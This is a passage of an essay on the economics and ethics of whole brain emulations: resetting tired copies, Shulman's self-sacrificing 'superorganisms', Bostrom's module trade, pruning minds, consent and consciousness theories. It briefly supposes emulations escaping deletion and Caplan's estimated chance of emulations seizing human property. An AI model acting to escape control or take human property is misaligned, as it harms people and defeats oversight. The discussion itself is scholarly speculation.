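Even if breaks are as valuable as Hanson thinks, an employer could avoid giving them by replacing a tired emulation with a copy saved when it was rested, as Alexander's review describes. A surgeon's emulation might sleep once and work until it tired, and a copy saved after that sleep would then do the next operation.

Hanson's book supplies figures for estimating the gain. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. After an hour's work it is down by 6 per cent, and six minutes' rest restores it. Over those 66 minutes, the worker produces

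$$\frac{60 \times 0.97}{66} \approx 0.88$$

of what someone who never tired would produce. An employer who loads a rested copy every hour gets 0.97, or about 10 per cent more. The gain could be larger for difficult work. The author of *How Long Can People Usefully Work?* relies mainly on productive people's own reports, which typically mention three to five hours of intense concentration a day. A saved copy could be at the start of those hours every time.

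Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers which emulations would outcompete others. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, identify the state in which it worked best, and start every short task from there. He estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour, but it requires enormous numbers of copies to accept deletion. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

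Shulman therefore expects "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid others for hardware. The group could also experiment more freely with simulated drugs and surgery. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but the group could delete those copies and keep the rare successes.

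People willing to join may not be hard to find. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards saying that a person survives if their body is destroyed while a machine builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned towards saying that the person dies. Shulman notes that accepting a successor is different from accepting deletion on the grounds that a copy of you exists elsewhere. But he thinks some people would accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

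Such groups also need their members to stay loyal. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson presents Shulman as thinking that values take up little storage in a large mind, so sharing the same values across many minds would take few resources. Nobody knows how to find a brain's values and store them separately. But an employer who copies the whole brain copies its loyalties too, and can delete each copy before its loyalties change.

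The minds in Shulman's groups could remain whole. Each could remember friends and holidays and be able to daydream, even though it would exist for an hour and spend that hour working. Copying a mind at its best moment also leaves less for stimulants to improve. Hanson could therefore be right that employers would keep the human mind largely intact, and Alexander could also be right that hardly any worker would have free time.

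Some of Hanson's other points apply less to short-lived copies. A copy that runs for only an hour gains little from a new friendship, and damage that would take a week to appear doesn't affect the employer. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, so the copies would keep bonds formed earlier. But some longer-lived emulations must first form those bonds and learn the job. The case for keeping a mind whole is therefore stronger for them than for a copy that repeats one short task.

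### Bostrom's trade in mental modules

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Bostrom imagines competition breaking minds into separate modules. An uploaded person who could hire a specialised arithmetic module would not need to be good at arithmetic, and the same might be true of language and eventually of planning. If specialists did each job better, those who bought their services would outcompete those who kept a complete set of abilities. In the end, only modules trading with each other might remain. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls such an economy "a Disneyland without children", technologically magnificent but with nobody there to benefit.

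Bostrom says people do not already trade parts of their minds because brains do not store ideas in a common format and speech links people slowly. He thinks uploads might adopt shared standards. He accepts that the most efficient arrangement might resemble a human mind, but sees no strong reason to expect it.

Emulated brains would differ in wiring as much as the human brains they were copied from, so a module cut from one person's language areas would not fit another person's, though it might fit a copy of the same person. Trade in modules might therefore begin inside clans, since an accountant and a lawyer copied from one original would still have mostly the same wiring.

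The mailing-list correspondent who disagreed with Hanson about modularity pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which can already move a robotic limb using a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. But these devices replace only the route from decision to movement. The patient's brain still has to make the decision, so the devices are weak evidence that an engineer could separate language from planning.

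Bostrom's argument also casts doubt on Hanson's expectation that social bonds would survive. He suggests that people developed some of their charm, humour and art as signals of qualities that others could not check directly. If an employer could inspect a worker's mind or test a thousand copies, these signals would be less useful.

Bostrom's conclusion also requires that no human owners remain to benefit from the modules' work. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to his book, suggests that ordinary people with some invested capital would do quite well, provided that nobody took too much of it and their population did not grow too fast. The economist Bryan Caplan is less optimistic on Econlib, because fast emulations might live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of them had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance over the whole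 year at about 40 per cent, a figure that corresponds to roughly 100 generations.

### When a small change pays

In a comment on Hanson's reply to Alexander, a reader pointed out that even a modest tweak to an emulation could take over an industry. If one emulation did the same work with 10 per cent less computing, employers would switch to it, and its developers could charge for the licence. A tweak that saved $1 an hour on each of a million copies running day and night would be worth nearly $9 billion a year.

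Small savings can also add up, since 50 successive cuts of 10 per cent would leave only about half a per cent of the original computing. But many of these savings might come from better programming, which would leave the mind unchanged. Competition can gradually produce a stripped-down worker only if each step makes the worker more profitable. For example, deleting a lawyer's capacity for friendship might make the lawyer worse at the job unless an engineer also redesigned how the lawyer judged clients. An employer who tried only the deletion would then reverse it.

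The developers also have to be paid. Shulman expects enormous incentives to pirate improved workers, because emulated labour would be such a large part of business costs. A superorganism could protect its discoveries better, because its members could agree not to make too many copies of themselves.

### Who owns the copies and what the law allows

An emulation that owned itself could refuse a tweak. But if it earned only subsistence wages, it might then be unable to pay for its hardware, so self-ownership alone would protect it only while it had savings or valuable skills.

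Hanson thinks low wages would also make slavery unattractive. If a free emulation's pay barely covers its running costs, an owner saves almost nothing by not paying it. This assumes that an owned worker produces no more than a free one. Caplan disputes that, because an owner could threaten a worker who can't leave. Hanson answers that research suggests threats of pain are useful only for routine physical work. Caplan replies that the research studied people who were free to quit, and points to the Soviet scientists who built an atomic bomb quickly under Stalin.

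He also argues that past slave owners had to limit punishment because they did not know how much a worker could do. If they had threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile, they would have had to kill 90 per cent of their slaves. The owner of a thousand copies of the same worker would have a much better idea of what each could do. The bomb project is only one case, and a scientist can both fear punishment and want to succeed. But if employers could use threats or reward switches without the worker's consent, the outcome Alexander describes would require far fewer technical advances.

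A law could forbid this, or require an emulation's consent before anyone copied or altered it. Hanson thinks strong global rules on copying would need intrusive surveillance. Shulman adds that a country with strict rules might fall behind one without them, and then either abandon its rules or lose the power to defend them.

How far a permissive country would pull ahead of a strict one depends on how fast an economy of emulations could grow. Hanson thinks it might double every month or even faster. With monthly doubling, the permissive country would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and a strict neighbour that stood still would have no time to respond. Caplan considers such growth wildly unlikely. If the permissive country grew by 4 per cent a year and the strict one by 3 per cent, the gap after ten years would be about 10 per cent, which many voters might accept.

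Superorganisms might help to enforce an agreement between countries against stripped-down workers. Shulman imagines joint inspection teams made up of copies that each side trusts. After each inspection, the countries would restore the team to an earlier saved state so that it could not take secrets home. This would require inspectors who accept losing their memories of the inspection.

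## The moral standing of a mind that has been cut down

If pruning an emulation wronged nobody, countries would have little reason to restrict stripped-down workers. Whether pruning wrongs anyone depends largely on whether the pruned emulation can feel anything. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), writers on the subject generally accept that the ability to feel pain is enough to give a being moral status, which means that others can have obligations towards it. Pruning might also produce a mind that thinks and wants things but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and it is less clear what anyone would owe such a mind.

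### Which cuts might end experience

If Mandelbaum's biological theory is right, no emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious, however much of the brain it kept. On some other theories, whether an emulation would be conscious depends on which parts the engineer removes.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that most of the brain's specialised processes work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Deleting an emulated translator's visual regions would blind her, but her brain could still broadcast the meaning of a sentence. Cutting the long-distance connections that carry the broadcast might end her experience altogether. A language region running alone would have nothing to broadcast to, so it would probably not be conscious.

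Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, instead holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, taken together, physically affect one another in ways that separate groups of them could not. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that an ordinary computer has almost none of this integration, whatever program it runs, because integration depends on how the chip's components affect one another. An emulation might be conscious on hardware that had a physical part for each neuron. Even a silent neuron would then contribute to experience, because it could have fired. Deleting all the silent neurons, as Pugliese and colleagues did in their fly model, might therefore change what an emulation feels without changing what any remaining neuron does.

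Others think feeling begins in the brainstem. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker pointed to children born with most of the cortex missing, some of whom smile at familiar people and seem to prefer certain music. Critics reply that many of these children have some surviving cortex, and that their reactions might not involve feeling. If Merker is right, an engineer could delete nearly everything that makes an emulation intelligent and leave its ability to suffer intact. The engineer would have little reason to delete the brainstem, because it contains few of the brain's neurons and keeps the cortex awake.

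The table shows what each theory seems to imply for three kinds of deletion. The middle column assumes hardware on which an emulation could be conscious according to integrated information theory.

| What the engineer removes | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Brainstem views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the cortex | Probably no experience | Much less experience, perhaps none | Simple feelings could remain |
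| The ability to form lasting memories | Experience continues from moment to moment | Experience continues, perhaps in altered form | Experience continues |
| Emotional regions of the cortex | Experience continues with less emotion | Experience continues in altered form | Basic feelings could remain |

The theories disagree partly because they were developed to explain different things. Baars wanted to explain how people can use and report what they perceive, Tononi started from the structure of experience, and Merker was interested in how an animal weighs its needs against its surroundings. In 2025 a group of laboratories, the Cogitate Consortium, published tests of Baars's and Tononi's theories on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. Tests on a pruned emulation would be harder to interpret because, unlike those volunteers, it might be unable to say what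 it saw.

Better evidence might not settle the matter either. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* argues that people partly have to choose what they mean by "suffering". Suppose an engineer takes the brain's reaction to a burn and removes memory, then self-awareness, then the wish for the pain to stop. Most people would stop caring about what remained at some point, but they would probably disagree about when.

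Sandberg proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. For a pruned emulation, the closest comparison may be a person with the same brain damage. This comparison works well enough for an emulation that cannot form memories, since nobody would have thought it acceptable to hurt Henry Molaison, who could not form new memories, because he would forget it. It gives little guidance about a mind that has lost 99.5 per cent of its synapses, because no living person is in that condition.

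Size alone is a poor guide to a mind's moral standing. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region, because its regions formed a fairly complex network that was in some ways more like an organism than a much larger model built to solve problems.

### Taking an ability away or leaving it out

Suppose the translator's emulation has been running for a year and loves music. An engineer who deletes this love to reduce distraction takes away something the emulation valued. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. Being made of software is not obviously such a difference. If it isn't, the deletion is comparable to operating on a person's brain without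 permission.

The engineer could instead edit the stored file before anyone runs it. This copy has never heard music, so nobody seems to lose anything. An employer could add that the copy would not otherwise exist and that its life is worth living. Philosophers call the difficulty of saying how an act harms someone who would not have existed without it the non-identity problem.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, reject a similar defence. They borrow an example from Schwitzgebel, who says that supporting a colleague's pay rise would not entitle him to punch her in the nose. The example shows that someone can be wronged even if their life is good overall, and Bradley and Saad count limiting a mind's abilities for somebody else's benefit as such a wrong. It does not fully rebut the employer's defence, because the colleague would exist with or without the pay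 rise.

The copy would also remember having loved music. To the copy, it would be as if the engineer had removed the love while it slept. Removing the memories too would spare it the sense of loss, but would mean deleting more. So editing the file first seems clearly better only if the copy doesn't miss what it lacks.

Extracting a language region as a tool raises fewer worries about moral standing. On the global workspace and brainstem views, the region would probably feel nothing, so it would be more like donated tissue than a damaged person. The donor would still have a claim to privacy, because her language regions might reveal names and phrases she had learned from her family. Engineers might add memory, goals and a way of staying alert to make the tool more useful, and each addition would make it harder to assume that the tool felt nothing.

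### Consent before and after copying

The translator might agree, before her brain is scanned, to let an employer prune the copy. Whether the copy has also agreed depends on how copying affects a person's identity. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* describes Michael Cerullo's view that one person's identity can branch into several copies. On that view, the copy would itself have made the agreement before the scan.

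*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, reports that some supporters of emulation disagree. They believe each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating it would kill someone. On that view, the translator would have been consenting for somebody else. Parents do this for their children, but normally only when the treatment is meant to help the child.

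Even a promise made by the copy itself would not settle the matter. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, volunteers can withdraw from a study at any time. The translator's agreement could reasonably prevent her from demanding the scan back, for example, but it is a much weaker reason to operate on a copy that now refuses.

An engineer could therefore start the whole copy, explain the plan and ask for its consent. That consent would mean something only if a first refusal were binding, because an employer who disliked the answer could otherwise reload the file and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of producing a yes, 1,000 attempts would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one.

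Pruning would make it harder for the copy to withdraw consent. To do so, the copy would have to understand what it had lost, object, and tell somebody, and pruning might have removed any of these abilities. If engineers judged each deletion only by the quality of the translations, they would have no reason to keep the circuits for complaining about headaches, even if the headaches remained. A frozen emulation that did object would forget doing so, and might repeat the same objection to its employer every morning.

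A pruned copy's contentment would not prove much either. Bradley and Saad point out that engineers cannot get a mind's consent to the process that produces it. Their example is an emulation averaged from thousands of brain scans, which has no single earlier self to ask. A copy of one translator has an earlier self, so the difficulty is smaller, but it is still doubtful whether her answer covers the copy. Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a treatment mainly benefits others, as doctors do when somebody offers a kidney to a stranger.

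A partial solution would be to keep the whole copy in storage and run it occasionally as a guardian for the pruned one. It would know the translator's wishes better than an outsider could, and could stop the work. But the whole copy would not know what being pruned felt like. Running it would also be expensive: at $40,000 an hour, a ten-hour inspection would cost $400,000.

### A worker that cannot suffer

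According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. A simulated painkiller could be safer than a real one because an emulation has no liver or stomach to damage. An emulated bookkeeper without a body also has little need for pain as a warning of injury.

But Bradley and Saad expect that disabling an emulation's pain centre would impair its ability to function. Even without physical pain, an emulation could be lonely, frightened or bored. An engineer who removed every unpleasant feeling might produce a worker like Elliot, who could pass intelligence tests but not hold down a job. Employers might therefore not want the emulations that are least likely to suffer.

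If it were possible to remove an emulation's capacity to suffer, the moral result could depend on what else was removed. A copy that could still feel pleasure would still matter morally, and might be better off than the original. If the engineer removed pleasure too, and if only beings that can feel pleasure or suffering matter, nobody could harm the copy. Removing both capacities from the file before its first run might then be harmless, but removing them from a running emulation would be closer to killing than to anaesthesia, because it would take away the only thing that made the emulation matter.

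The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that only pleasure and pain matter morally. He imagines beings called Vulcans, who are conscious and have serious aims but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial reason. Sandberg is unsure whether a being needs any experience at all to matter morally. If either doubt is justified, removing the translator's pain and pleasure would reduce the ways an employer could harm it, but would not make it acceptable for the employer to treat it in any way they liked.

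An engineer might prefer to make the worker enjoy its job. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to fly into the sun for science. It feels great joy in doing so and believes it chose the mission freely. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it is permissible to create people who want above all to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that if the mission were trivial, such a being would lack self-respect and creating it would be wrong. Bradley and Saad add that a mind should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them. Pruning could remove that chance along with the suffering. Petersen's defence is also harder to apply to a pruned emulation, because he imagines designing someone from nothing, whereas pruning deleted other wishes that the translator already had.

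These arguments assume that engineers can tell whether the suffering has gone. Bradley and Saad warn that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering itself. They also expect neuroscience to be unable to interpret unusual brain states, and raise the possibility of "alien harms" that no human could undergo or imagine.

### The versions that fail

Even if the finished worker felt nothing, some of the versions deleted during development might have felt something. In Bradley and Saad's story, a company develops an emulation, Emma, by trial and error, deleting many copies along the way. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of processing before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before she can think coherently. The story is an illustration, and its figures are invented. A pruning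 project would probably need far less processing, because it would start from a copy that already worked.

The total time could still be large. Mahdavi and colleagues' most successful searches of a fly circuit tested fewer than 100 candidates. If an engineer tested 100 versions of the translator 32 times each, and every test lasted a day, the versions would live through nearly nine years altogether. Shorter tests would reduce this but might miss faults like Elliot's, so testing a pruned worker more carefully may mean that damaged minds spend more time being tested.

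*Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses whether many copies of one brain should each count in full, and connects this question with the value people place on diversity. Even if identical copies counted for less, pruned copies might not, because each would have different damage and perhaps a different experience.

Backups might make deletion less serious. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson speculates that a living brain may depend on quantum states that nobody can copy. Killing a person would then destroy something irreplaceable, whereas a deleted emulation could be restored from a backup. He thinks this could give emulations a different moral status, whether or not they are conscious. Being able to restore an emulation would not excuse a painful test, however, and a backup made before the test would not contain the damaged version's later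 experiences. Sandberg has also asked what it means to "kill" one version while others are still running, as summarised in Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014).

Sandberg is concerned that a bad scan of a person could produce a flawed emulation to whom its makers owed a duty of care, Live Science reports. Gizmodo describes his worry that an emulation could have rights but a life not worth experiencing, and that its makers would then have to decide whether to switch it off or store it indefinitely. Inverse reports that he told an audience "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses".

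Storing frozen emulations would at least be fairly practical, because all the versions would share the original's synapses. Each version would need only a list of its remaining neurons, which would take about 11 gigabytes, and a record of its current activity. The makers could keep it until they could repair it or had better evidence that it had never felt anything. Bradley and Saad reply that saving backups reduces wrongful destruction but increases wrongful creation, and they ask what would stop someone from deleting the backups later. Still, pausing a version in pain stops the pain and, unlike deletion, can be reversed.

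### Rules for brain organoids

Researchers already work with partial human brains called organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The legal scholar Henry Greely has warned that suffering would be hard to recognise in such tissue because, as Discover Magazine explains, it has no body to express pain with. An emulation pruned for translation might also be unable to express pain, but engineers could compare its activity with recordings of the whole emulation in pain.

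The main international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. In the 2021 version, the society found no evidence that brain organoids are conscious or feel pain, and did not require specialised review for ordinary experiments on them in a dish. It told researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids become more complex. Its 2025 update focused on embryo models. In November 2025, researchers and ethicists including the Stanford scientist Sergiu Pașca called in *Science* for a continuing international process to monitor and advise on organoid research.

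The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a more specific rule, which is to treat an organoid as possibly sentient if it has a working brainstem that controls arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An emulation that had lost half its cortex but kept its brainstem would easily qualify.

Organoids are a useful comparison mainly because researchers build them up from cells, while a pruned emulation starts as a copy of a whole person. It is reasonable to presume that a tiny organoid feels nothing until there is some evidence that it does. An emulation should be presumed to have experiences, at least until so much has been cut that several theories of consciousness imply none remain. Consent also differs, because the translator's copy might remember signing the form and have changed its mind, while an organoid has no memory of its donor's agreement.

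Software receives much less scrutiny. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study that simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and described virtual interventions as having no limits, unlike those on living people. Treating interventions as unlimited is probably harmless for present models, but it would be a poor rule for a human emulation.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes the strictest proposal, a global moratorium on research that might create conscious machines. *The problem of artificial suffering* summarises his case, which rests on the risk of an explosion of suffering. The moratorium would prevent pruning experiments, but also emulations that might replace laboratory animals. *Sims and Vulnerability* treats the vulnerability of emulated minds as mainly a matter of institutional design rather than individual ethics. This seems right for pruned workers, who could not protect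 themselves from whoever paid for their hardware.

Linssen and Koene propose legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests for emulations. They are concerned partly with customers who want to continue their own lives as emulations. Even missed synapses in a scan could erase or distort their memories, and only the rich might be able to afford the best version. A minimum standard would protect these customers from accidentally becoming pruned emulations, but an emulation deliberately pruned to work as a translator would fail the tests. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether failing made the translator illegal to run or only excluded it from protection.
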